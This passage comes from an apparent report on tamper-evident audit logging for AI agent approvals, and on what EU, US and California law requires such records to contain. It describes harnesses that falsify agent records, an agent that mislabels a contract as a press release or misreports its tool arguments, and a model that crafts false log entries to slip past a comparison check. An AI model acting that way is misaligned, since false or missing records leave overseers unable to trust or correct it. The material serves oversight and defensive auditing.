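|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15:21:10, the agent asks to send a contract to press@example.net | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 15:40:05, user:alvarez approves the request in entry 1 | 7c1e | b240 |
| 3 | 15:40:09, the mail gateway accepts the message | b240 | 09fa |

The log doesn't have to store the last column, since anyone with the entries can calculate it.

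Suppose an administrator changes the recipient in entry 1 to the client's own address. The hash of entry 1 becomes e5d3, but entry 2 still stores 7c1e, so a checking program reports a break. The administrator could replace 7c1e with e5d3, but that changes the hash of entry 2, and entry 3 no longer matches. Once the administrator updates entry 3 as well, the chain passes the check.

Rebuilding a longer chain is hardly more difficult. Sharif estimates that hashing an entry takes about 0.11 milliseconds, so a program could redo 100,000 entries in about 11 seconds. The chain therefore stops someone who can't rewrite the later entries, but not someone who controls the whole log.

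A plain hash chain leaves the newest entry unprotected, because no later entry stores that entry's hash. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing the last entry both times. They also created alternative versions of the log that shared its early entries and then diverged. The chain alone exposed none of these, while comparison with hashes stored elsewhere exposed all of them. These results follow from how hash chains work, so they don't measure how often firms would catch real tampering.

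### Checkpoints, signatures and timestamps

A checkpoint is a copy of the latest hash, held by another party. Suppose the firm sends the hash 09fa to an outside auditor at 16:00 on 6 March. If the administrator rebuilds the chain in September, it will end in a different hash, and the auditor can see that something has changed. The auditor doesn't need a copy of the log to hold a checkpoint, and can't read the emails from the hash.

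Someone can still rewrite entries added since the last checkpoint. At one entry per second, a checkpoint every 100 entries leaves less than two minutes of the log exposed, while one every 1,000 entries leaves about 17 minutes.

The checkpoint could go on a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that this would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network. They think it would mainly help in disputes between organizations that never agreed on a neutral party. For internal audits, they think storage that prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file is enough. A firm that can name an auditor in its contract with the client probably doesn't need a blockchain either.

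A checkpoint kept inside the firm is less convincing to the client. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log in the operator's systems may provide evidence of tampering, but others still have to trust the operator.

Someone also has to examine and compare the checkpoints. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) considers a dishonest log keeper who shows one version of the log to a client and another to an auditor. Each version can be valid and correctly signed, so they would discover the difference only by comparing checkpoints. A log keeper who knows that nobody will examine a particular checkpoint can safely tamper with the entries it covers.

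Crosby and Wallach also arranged the hashes in a tree, which lets a firm prove that one entry belongs to a log without handing over the rest. For a log of 80 million events, a hash chain might need 800 MB for such a proof, while their prototype needed 3 KB. With a tree, the firm could show the client the entry for the press email without revealing emails about other clients.

A digital signature ties an entry to a secret key, so nobody without the key can forge an entry with a valid signature. Nian and colleagues rank signed logs above logs that are only hash-chained, because outsiders can verify signatures without relying on the original system. But an administrator who holds the key can still rebuild the chain and sign it again, so the key should be held by a separate recording program, where neither the agent nor the people who run it can access it.

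A trusted timestamp comes from an outside service, which adds the time to a hash and signs both. The timestamp shows that the hashed content existed by then. If the administrator rebuilt the chain in September, the new version would get a September date. A timestamp can't show that an entry is true, because the service would also stamp a false one. Sharif estimates that each request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so it makes sense to timestamp entries in batches.

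A firm may also have to erase personal data from the log, and the law may set how long it must keep the rest. Deleting an entry would break the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by calculating each entry's hash from a fingerprint of the sensitive content. The firm can then erase the content itself, and the chain still passes the check. The system adds an entry to record the erasure.

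### Two histories that leave the same log

In Zhao's example, the agent's signed, hash-chained log passed the check even though it was missing one of the four emails in the mail gateway's record.

Zhao proves that no amount of protection for the log's entries can reveal whether an action was left out. In one possible history of March, the agent sends emails A and B, each with a valid grant. In another, it also sends email C without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The log contains only A and B in both histories, with the same hashes, signatures and checkpoints.

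An auditor who reads only this log must reach the same conclusion in both histories. The only safe conclusion is that the log doesn't show whether every email had a grant, since "yes" would be wrong in the second history and "no" would be wrong in the first. An independent record from the mail gateway would show whether C was sent, because C would appear in it only in the second history.

The proof assumes that the gateway's record is accurate, and that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out of the log but never invent any. In practice, a log can contain invented entries, so an outsider also has to check that the logged approvals and emails happened.

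### What the Hearsay study found

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether outsiders can check the records that harnesses write. The study first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had nothing like this, and the other three had only a log written by the framework itself. One of those logs had a checksum, but the framework calculated that too.

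Language models examined the code and had to quote the relevant lines. A model from a second company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that met the standard. People did not recheck the answers to this particular question. The study excluded Claude Code because its source code isn't public.

The researchers then added a hash chain to the log of the coding tool aider and made the tool write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain passed the check in all 28 runs. The check could hardly have detected the changes, because the tool calculated the hashes after falsifying the records.

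Records can also be incomplete when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar omission occurred in 19 of its 28 runs in one set of tests. The rejected calls never ran, but a reader of the record would not learn that the agent had attempted them. Of the 365 unaltered records that the researchers compared with an outside account, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

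Without a second record to compare against, careful readers missed most alterations. The researchers took 115 records and made one change to a copy of each, such as turning a failed test into a passed one. Groups of three people read each original and each altered copy, without knowing which was which. By majority vote, they flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The readers were volunteers who knew the researchers, so professional auditors might do better. But the researchers had refined the changes until a language model could not reliably pick out the altered copy, even when shown both versions.

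Dai and colleagues kept a ledger outside the harness. It recorded every message between the harness and the model, every program that ran and every file that changed. Software compared this ledger with the harness's record, looking for events missing from the record and entries with no matching event. In a test whose rules the researchers had fixed beforehand, the software found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It reported gaps in 15 of those records, where SWE-agent had in fact dropped tool calls.

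In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exceptions chosen in advance. Most of these false alarms came from one harmless difference, and only one false alarm remained after the researchers added more exceptions. A firm setting up its own comparison should expect to adjust its exceptions in a similar way.

The study covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes. It gives good evidence about missing and invented steps, but it didn't test records of human approvals because the researchers set the commercial-style tools to answer every confirmation automatically.

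### Choosing a second writer

A second writer is a system outside the agent's control that keeps its own record of the same events. The firm should choose one that every relevant action must pass through and that records enough detail to identify each action. An email approval needs two such systems, because the mail gateway can confirm that the email was delivered but usually has no record of who approved it.

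| Second writer | What its record can confirm | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway | The recipient, the time and the attachment's hash | Who approved the email, and files that left by another route, such as a web upload |
| Payment system or bank | The amount, the payee and whether the payment went through | Why the firm paid, and payments from an account at another bank |
| Authorization server | Which account approved a grant, when, and what it covered | Whether the agent used the grant as intended, and actions that needed no grant |

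The gateway should calculate the attachment's hash itself. If it copies the hash from the agent's request, the two records will match even when the agent has attached the wrong file.

In a more elaborate example of this problem, Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed a failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model. The false result appeared in the harness's record and in the part of the ledger that recorded messages to the model. The other part of the ledger, which tracked the programs that ran, revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred. A second writer should therefore observe the action's effect directly instead of relying on what the agent received or reported.

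How independent the second writer has to be depends on who is checking the record. A gateway run by the IT department is probably independent enough for a firm that wants to know whether its agent logs everything. A client who accuses the whole firm of covering something up would find a record at a bank or an outside email provider more persuasive, because the firm controls the gateway. In the Hearsay study, the model provider's own copies of 708 model calls matched the researchers' ledger exactly, so someone who distrusted the researchers could have checked the ledger against those copies.

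The second writer can also lose entries, as the authorization server in Zhao's example did. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside recorders number the events on each channel consecutively. If the gateway's log goes from message 20416 to 20418, a reader can tell that message 20417 is missing. Numbering doesn't reveal an email that never passed through the gateway, so the firm also has to block other routes out.

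### Reconciling the two records

To compare the records for a given day, the firm starts with the gateway's list of external emails from the agent's account and looks for the matching log entry and approval for each one. It then starts with each approval and looks for a delivery. The first pass finds actions missing from the agent's log, and the second finds approvals that didn't lead to a delivery or invented entries.

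| Result | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| A delivery with no log entry | The agent used an unlogged route, the log lost an entry, or a person used the account |
| A logged email with no delivery | The email failed or is still waiting, the entry is false, or the gateway lost its record |
| A delivery with a different attachment hash | The agent changed the file after the approval, or the gateway modified it |
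| A delivery timed before its approval | The agent acted too early, or the two systems' clocks disagree |

A mismatch is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself prove that the agent did anything wrong. The firm should keep the explanation it reaches and the evidence for it.

Comparing an agent's report with its recorded tool calls has to include the arguments. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an error in which an agent reported searching in Montreal when its tool call had specified Ashburn. Comparing only the tool names would have missed this error.

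Checking a record only for expected entries can miss deletions. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a test of financial agents, deleted tool calls from the records of 48 runs. Comparing each record with a second one exposed the deletions in all 48 runs, but checking for required calls exposed them in only 24, because the calls deleted from the others were optional. The same program wrote both records, though, so a fault in it could have removed an event from both.

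Each ledger entry should match only one entry in the record, so that a firm doesn't let one approval account for two emails. In the Hearsay study, a language model that knew the comparison rules tried to add false entries without setting off an alarm. All 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence succeeded, because the software found the original in the ledger and accepted the copy. After the researchers allowed each ledger entry to match only once, all 50 further attempts failed. The stricter rule also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one tool.

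Rejected requests need a different check. An email that is never sent leaves no record at the gateway, so comparing the harness's log with deliveries would not reveal a rejected request missing from the log. The program that shows requests to approvers can keep its own numbered list of them, including those that people reject or never answer. This list would still omit any request that the harness discards before passing it on, as SWE-agent did.

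### A proposed standard format

Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* proposes a standard for agent logs across products. It uses hash chains, with optional signatures and timestamps, and recommends that a component separate from the agent write the log in higher-trust systems. For high-risk AI systems, it would require one entry before any action that changes something outside the agent and another afterward. The earlier entry matters because a log written only afterward can't show that anyone checked the action first.

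The proposal has little official standing. The current version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027 unless someone updates or replaces it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) lists it as Sharif's individual draft. No working group backs it, unlike the draft on agent identity by Kasselman and colleagues. A vendor that advertises "IETF-compliant audit trails" based on Sharif's draft would be overstating the draft's status.

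The format would also need additions for sign-offs. It has an optional field for human intervention, which holds an identifier for the person, a reason and the action the agent would otherwise have taken. It has no standard fields for what the approver saw, how long they had or how many requests were waiting.

### A complete record for the press email

Suppose the firm had sent the request for the press email through its authorization server, as its policy required, and had held the email as a draft until Alvarez decided. A separate approval service, run by the IT department, displayed the request and stored the circumstances of the decision. The complete record might look like this, with invented values where the example doesn't supply them:

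| Field | Value | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identifier | tx-23, request number 813 | Approval service |
| Agent and version | doc-agent 2.4.1 | Harness |
| Person who started the run | user:alvarez | Authorization server |
| Proposed action | Send the held draft to press@example.net, with hashes of the text and the attachment (41ab…07) | Mail gateway |
| Agent's explanation | "The approved press release" | Harness, copying the agent's words |
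| Earlier attempts | None | Approval service |
| Rule in force | External email policy, version 7 | Policy system |
| What the approver saw | Snapshot c93e, card layout 12 | Approval service |
| Times | Requested 15:21:10, displayed 15:39:58, decided 15:40:05 | Approval service |
| Workload | 34 other requests waiting, 112 decisions already made that session | Approval service |
| Deadline | The request expires at 16:00 | Approval service |
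| Attachment opened on this screen | No | Approval service |
| Other information relied on | Left blank | Alvarez |
| Decision | A person approved this action individually, without edits | Authorization server |
| Account and sign-in method | user:alvarez, passkey | Authorization server |
| Role at that moment | Client team, with authority to release documents | Staff directory |
| Grant | g-5540, for this recipient and attachment, one use, valid until 18:00 | Authorization server |
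| Condition checked before sending | No withdrawal of consent on file at 15:40:08 | Client file system |
| Outcome | Message 20417 accepted at 15:40:09, attachment hash 41ab…07 | Mail gateway |
| Reconciliation | One request, one grant and one delivery matched on 7 March | Compliance team |
| Integrity | Hash of the previous entry and a signature, for each log entry | Logging service |
| Checkpoint | 09fa, received at 16:00 on 6 March | Outside auditor |

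The firm would store these fields in several entries, connected by the shared identifier.

Only two fields come from the harness, and one of them is wrong because the agent called the file a press release when it was a contract. An investigator could discover this by retrieving the file that matches the attachment's hash. The record also shows that Alvarez both started the run and approved the email, taking seven seconds to approve it and not opening the attachment on that screen.

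No other system can confirm the display time or the number of waiting requests, and these fields might show that the managers who assign Alvarez's work assigned too much. Those managers should therefore not be able to edit them.

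## What the law requires organizations to record

Most of the fields in the press email's record are good practice, but no general law requires them. The EU's AI Act will require logs and human oversight for a limited group of AI systems, but for most of these it doesn't specify what the log must contain about an approver. US rules for drug makers and stockbrokers are older and more exact about signatures. Under data-protection rules in Europe and California, it matters whether a person took a real part in the decision.

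### When an agent counts as high-risk

The AI Act reserves its main logging and oversight duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways for a system to qualify. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, such as some medical devices. The second is to be intended for a use listed in Annex III of the Act by its provider, the company that develops or markets it.

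According to the law firm Arthur Cox, Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The annex lists particular uses within each area, such as filtering job applications. It doesn't list summarizing documents and emailing them, so Alvarez's agent is probably outside the high-risk rules.

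The size of a possible loss doesn't determine whether an agent counts as high-risk under the Act. An agent that pays €2 million to a supplier might not count, while one that screens applicants for a summer job would. A firm that sorts actions into tiers by potential harm will therefore get a different list from the Act's, and the firm needs both lists.

Adding an approver doesn't take a system off the list. According to Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines say that human involvement can't change a system's purpose, and that the Act already requires oversight of high-risk systems. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't take a system off the list either. If one agent extracts facts from applications, another scores them and a third drafts the rejections, the guidelines treat the three as a single system.

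A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts applications into a standard format. Systems that profile people can't use this exemption. A provider that uses it still has to document why the system qualifies before selling it, and national authorities can ask to see the document.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents its agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the agent's intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes it. On this reading, an office agent sold as able to handle any task in a company could be high-risk even for a customer who uses it only to file receipts.

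A customer can also take on the provider's duties. Suppose a vendor clearly excludes hiring from an agent's uses, and a firm sets it up to rank job applicants anyway. The firm has changed the agent's intended purpose, so it legally becomes the provider of a high-risk system. A firm should therefore keep a dated note of what it set up each agent to do.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the European Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Firms should check whether the final version keeps the passage on general-purpose agents, because its consequences are so wide.

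### The logging duty in Article 12

The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the text of the logging rule. High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs have to make it possible to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
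- the provider's monitoring of the system after sale
- monitoring by the deployer, the organization that uses the system

For most high-risk systems, that is all the article requires, and it doesn't list the fields to record. The provider of an agent that screens job applications would have to work out which events matter, such as errors, model changes and scores that a recruiter overrode. Zhao points out that the article also doesn't specify which records would support a claim such as "a person approves every email".

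Article 12(3) is more specific, but it covers only remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Suppose a stadium's cameras match a visitor's face to a photo on a list of banned fans, and that the law allows the stadium to use such a system at all. The log must include at least:

- when each use of the system started and ended
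- the database that the system searched
- the input that led to the match, in this case the image of the visitor's face
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The last item is linked to Article 14(5), which requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify and confirm the match before the stadium acts on it. The log records who they were.

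This is the only place where Article 12 expressly requires a log to identify the people who checked a result, and the duty is narrow. The start and end times are those of the system's use, so they don't show how long each check took. The stadium must log the face image and the database, but it doesn't have to log the screen on which the two people compared the faces. The list also doesn't require the log to record each person's answer separately, so the log wouldn't distinguish two independent checks from a "primed" one like those in hospitals.

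EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum uses. Article 12(3) has no matching waiver. On a natural reading, the log must still identify whoever verifies a match, but its reference to Article 14(5) leaves some doubt.

### How compliance guides extend the duty

Several guides for businesses apply the biometric list to other systems. Compliance Kit's *Logging Obligation (Article 12 EU AI Act)* includes the identity of the people reviewing results among the mandatory logs for high-risk AI, and cites Article 12(2), which contains no such item. Logdy's guide to managing logs quotes three items from Article 12(3) as requirements for "systems making significant decisions about individuals", but Article 12(3) doesn't apply to some of those systems, such as software that rejects job applicants.

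This mistake could lead a firm to rely on evidence it doesn't have. If a vendor advertises logs that comply with Article 12, a customer who has read one of these guides might assume that the logs record each approver's name. A hiring agent's logs could comply without recording anyone's name, so the customer should ask for the list of fields.

The mistake can also cause trouble with employees. A firm that records every reviewer's name needs a legal basis for processing that personal data. It may well have one, since it has an interest in knowing who approved what, but it shouldn't tell its staff that Article 12(3) requires it to record their names.

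### What Article 14 requires of oversight

Article 14 mainly concerns how providers design their systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider builds oversight measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to put in place. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

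The recruiter who oversees a hiring agent must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves strangely, interpret its scores correctly, disregard or reverse them, and stop the agent. The article qualifies all of these requirements with "as appropriate and proportionate".

Apart from the two-person rule for biometric matches, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve an agent's actions before they take effect. For some uses, a provider might satisfy the article with a monitoring screen, an override and a stop button. A firm that adds an approval gate to its hiring agent is therefore choosing one form of oversight among several.

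The article also names automation bias, and the provider has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. A provider that offers only an on-screen warning is in a weak position, even if the warning seems to meet this requirement. The article as a whole requires effective oversight, and a warning did not protect the students in the flight-simulator experiment.

An authority would have difficulty showing that the oversight was ineffective, though. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives Article 14 as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle. An inspector can check that a system has a stop button, but has no comparable way to check whether the overseer is aware of relying on the system too much. Results from planted tests would be some of the best evidence a firm could offer, but Article 14 doesn't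 require them.

The Act does require providers to include an assessment of the oversight measures a system needs in their technical documentation, and to keep that documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. But these documents describe what should happen. As Zhao explains with the press email, a configuration that includes an approval step doesn't show whether anyone approved the emails sent in March; for that, you need the records of those emails.

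### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* reproduces the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page reproduces the deployer's. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. For a hiring agent, the vendor keeps the logs if it runs the agent on its own servers and holds them, and the firm using the agent keeps them if it runs the agent itself.

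Six months is a short time to keep a log that may be needed to investigate a complaint. Alvarez approved the press email on 6 March 2026. If the agent had been high-risk and the duty had already applied, the firm might have deleted the log on 7 September, leaving no log to check if a client complained on 20 September. The firm would then have had to argue that six months was appropriate to the system's purpose, which would have been difficult for a system whose mistakes often surface later.

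Another gap is that both articles cover only logs "automatically generated" by the high-risk system. The best evidence of a sign-off often comes from elsewhere, such as a separate approval service, an authorization server or a mail gateway. Those records probably don't count as logs of the AI system, so a firm could comply with the six-month rule and still lose the records that identify the approver. Firms should set one retention period for all records belonging to a sign-off.

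The retention period also needs an upper limit, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to delete or anonymize personal data when they no longer need it for its purpose. A firm might keep the approver's name and the decision for as long as a client could sue. Banks and other financial institutions have to keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires, often for longer than six months.

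Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An approver with 200 requests in one afternoon arguably lacks that support. The support requirement is the closest the article comes to regulating workload, but it sets no limit on the number of requests and no minimum time for each.

The deployer must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use of the system.

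### What a firm can infer about recording approvers

For high-risk systems other than biometric ones, a firm arguably needs to record who approved or rejected an output, even though Article 12 doesn't explicitly require it.

If an authority asks who oversaw the hiring agent's rejections in March 2028, and whether those people were competent, the firm can't answer without knowing who handled each rejection. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to answer with an organizational chart. It argues that they need evidence of who the named reviewer is, what authority that person has, what triggers an intervention, how problems are escalated, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

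Records of rejections and overrides also help with monitoring. If recruiters reversed 40 of the agent's 200 recommendations because it had marked down applicants with career gaps, the firm would have reason to suspect a risk to fundamental rights. But it would notice the pattern only if it had recorded the reversals and the reasons for them. Article 12 logs should therefore be able to capture events such as overrides.

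The argument against this reading is that lawmakers required names for one type of system, so a court could conclude that they deliberately left that requirement out for the others. A firm might also be able to use a staff schedule to show who was responsible, without a name in every log entry.

The argument for recording a name is stronger in practice, because a log can show who made the decision, while a schedule only shows who should have been working. Recording the name is a sensible precaution, but a vendor or consultant who presents it as an express legal requirement is wrong.

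A duty to record the circumstances of the decision is harder to infer. Neither Article 12 nor Article 14 requires a record of what the approver saw or how long they had. The screen must let a recruiter interpret the agent's score, but that doesn't mean the firm must keep a copy of the screen for each applicant. A firm that wants to prove its oversight was effective would be wise to keep copies for its most serious decisions.

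### When the duties start, and what standards exist

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

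The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26, but it allows the European Commission to limit several duties, including those in Articles 12, 14 and 19, for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. Makers of medical devices should watch for such a decision, which is due by 2 August 2027.

Systems already on the market can be exempt for longer. If a provider first sells a hiring agent in June 2027, the duties apply only once it significantly changes the agent's design on or after 2 December 2027. The exemption also covers other copies of the same type and model. Agents change often, and the regulation doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying model is a significant change, so a provider would take a risk by relying on this exemption for long. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August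 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

Providers and deployers of any AI system used at work must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning their ability to use AI with an understanding of its risks. The July amendment softened this duty, and firms don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* advises businesses to keep records of the measures they have taken. The firm with the press email could record when Alvarez learned how the agent works and where it tends to go wrong.

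Two technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail on logging. *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German electrical engineering association VDE, described both as drafts in December 2025. The European one, prEN 18229-1, covers logging among other topics and is intended to become a harmonized standard under the Act. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, covers only logging, and the European draft refers to it.

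The international draft would be more helpful for sign-offs than the Act. According to VDE, it lists interventions by users or operators as one of three triggers for logging, alongside routine operation and automated checks. The information to log includes timestamps and, "where privacy permits", user IDs. But the draft sets no fixed format, and most of the fields that VDE lists concern errors, so a provider could follow it and still omit what the approver saw.

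In July 2026, the EU cited the late arrival of standards as one reason for postponing the duties. A harmonized standard helps a provider prove compliance only after the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A customer whose vendor claims to follow either standard should ask which version the vendor used and whether the Commission has published a reference to it.

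### Token involvement under the GDPR

The GDPR already applies to many decisions that the AI Act will cover later. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

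A firm may therefore want to show that a decision was not "solely" automated because a person took part. Under guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities, token involvement is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines also advise firms to record, in their assessment of the risks to people's data, how far humans are involved and at what stage.

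The Dutch courts applied this to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber told the Amsterdam District Court that a team of employees examined such cases, and that two of them had to agree before a permanent deactivation. In 2021 the court accepted that this was enough human involvement.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown its employees' involvement to be much more than symbolic. Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and the drivers had had no real chance to be heard. The two-person rule was not enough, because the court lacked evidence of what the two people had contributed.

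In a ruling the same day on Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court treated automated deductions from drivers' earnings as decisions under Article 22. It ordered Ola to explain how its system made them.

The Uber ruling shows how a missing record can matter even when no law prescribes its fields. Uber would have had a much better chance of persuading the court if it had been able to produce, for each driver, the evidence on the reviewers' screens, the time they spent and their separate conclusions, along with some cases in which they had overruled the software. A log with only two names and "deactivate" would have added little.

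A person's sign-off may also come too late to take a decision outside Article 22. In its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding about a loan. The process may therefore still fall under Article 22 even if an employee at the lender signs every rejection the score suggests. Records of how often employees departed from the score, and why, would help show how heavily they relied on it.

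Article 22 doesn't cover most of what agents do. Sending a contract to a journalist may breach other parts of the GDPR, but it isn't a decision about a person in Article 22's sense. The article may change, since the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. Those proposals were still under negotiation when White & Case described them after the AI amendments took effect.

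### Electronic signatures in US drug regulation

US drug regulation is much more exact about the signature. Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in force since 1997, covers electronic records and signatures that companies keep under other Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship.

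Recording the meaning of each signature is useful, and most agent logs don't do it. Suppose an agent compiles the records for a batch of tablets and proposes its release. One employee signs to show that she reviewed the test results, and another signs to approve the release. If a patient later falls ill, an investigator can tell what each of them claimed to have done, which would be unclear if the log labeled both signatures "approved".

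Part 11 also requires companies to link each signature to its record so that nobody can remove it or copy it to another record by ordinary means. Each signature must belong to one person, and the company must verify that person's identity before assigning it. A signature that doesn't use biometrics needs at least two components, such as a user ID and a password. But during one continuous session, only the first signature needs both, so an employee could sign the next 100 records by retyping only the password.

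A separate FDA rule requires the production record for each drug batch to identify the people who performed and checked each significant step. If automated equipment performed the step, the record must identify the person who checked it. The rule goes further than the AI Act for most high-risk systems, and drug makers have worked with it for years. They generally have to keep these records for at least one year after the batch's expiration date.

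Still, Part 11's signature rules don't require a copy of the screen or a count of how many records the signer had waiting. Part 11 also doesn't apply to a drug company's ordinary emails. In 2003, the FDA announced that it would not normally enforce some of its provisions on audit trails and record retention, though it would continue to enforce the signature rules.

### Approvals by US stockbrokers

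For brokers, the rules focus on what the firm told its customers. Suppose an AI agent drafts an email promoting an investment fund to 40 retail customers. Under the rules of FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokers, a licensed supervisor usually must approve such a message before the firm first uses it. The firm must keep a copy of the message, the dates it first and last used it, the supervisor's name and the date of approval. It must also keep information about the source of any statistics or charts in the message.

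Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep copies of their business communications, and any approvals of them, for at least three years, and to keep them easily accessible for the first two. Brokers that store these records electronically can use storage that nobody can overwrite. Since 2023, they can instead use a system with a complete audit trail that lets someone recreate the original after a change or deletion.

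These retention rules would have helped the client in September. The approval, the message and the attachment would all still exist, and the broker could not easily alter them without leaving a trace.

Messages to 25 or fewer retail customers within 30 days count as correspondence. Supervisors typically review a selection of these messages, often after they are sent. For each review, FINRA requires evidence identifying the reviewer, the message, the date and any action taken on a significant problem. Under its rule, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review".

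That sentence is unusual because it distinguishes opening a message from reviewing it. If the agent's log showed that Alvarez had opened the attachment, a FINRA inspector would not accept that alone as evidence of a review. But the rule doesn't specify what would show that a reviewer had read the message, and it doesn't require the firm to record how long the review took.

In 2025, FINRA asked for comments on modernizing its supervision and recordkeeping rules, so a broker should check the current text before designing a system around these details.

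### California's definition of human involvement

California has written a definition of what a human reviewer has to do. It appears in the state privacy agency's regulations on automated decision-making, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisions about people's finances, housing, education, work or healthcare. A business whose reviewers are involved enough falls outside them. The reviewer must:

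- know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyze the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

A recruiter who clicks Approve on each of an agent's rejections without opening the applications would fail the second test. The business would then have to tell applicants about the technology, explain on request how it was used, and in many cases let them opt out. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

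The definition describes good approval better than the AI Act does, but it doesn't require a record of each review. A business that claims to fall outside the rules should keep one anyway, because the claim depends on what its reviewers did. For the recruiter, useful evidence would include the application as it appeared on screen, whether the recruiter opened it, and the recruiter's permission to reverse the agent's decision. Very short decision times across hundreds of applications would count against the business.

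Since October 2025, California's civil-rights regulations have required employers to keep, for at least four years, data from automated systems they use in employment decisions. That is eight times the AI Act's minimum, so an international firm that uses one hiring agent in both California and the EU would be wise to adopt the longer period where European data-protection law allows it.

### The rules compared

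The table shows what each regime requires organizations to record for each of the four questions about a sign-off. "No field" means that the rule doesn't prescribe anything to record, though a firm might still need the information to prove that it complied.

| Regime | Who decided? | On which action? | From what information? | Under what workload and time limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | No field, but overseers must be competent and have authority | Events relevant to risk and monitoring, with no fixed list | No field | No field |
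| AI Act, remote biometric identification (from December 2027) | The people who verified the result | The input that led to the match | The database searched, but not the reviewers' screen | Start and end of the system's use, but not of the review |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No field, but reviewers need competence and authority | No field | No field, but reviewers should consider all relevant data | No field |
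| US drug rules, Part 11 | The signer's printed name | The signed record, linked to the signature, and the signature's meaning | No field beyond the signed record | Date and time of signing only |
| US broker rules | The supervisor who approved or reviewed the message | A copy of the message | The source of statistics and charts in retail communications | Date of approval or review only |
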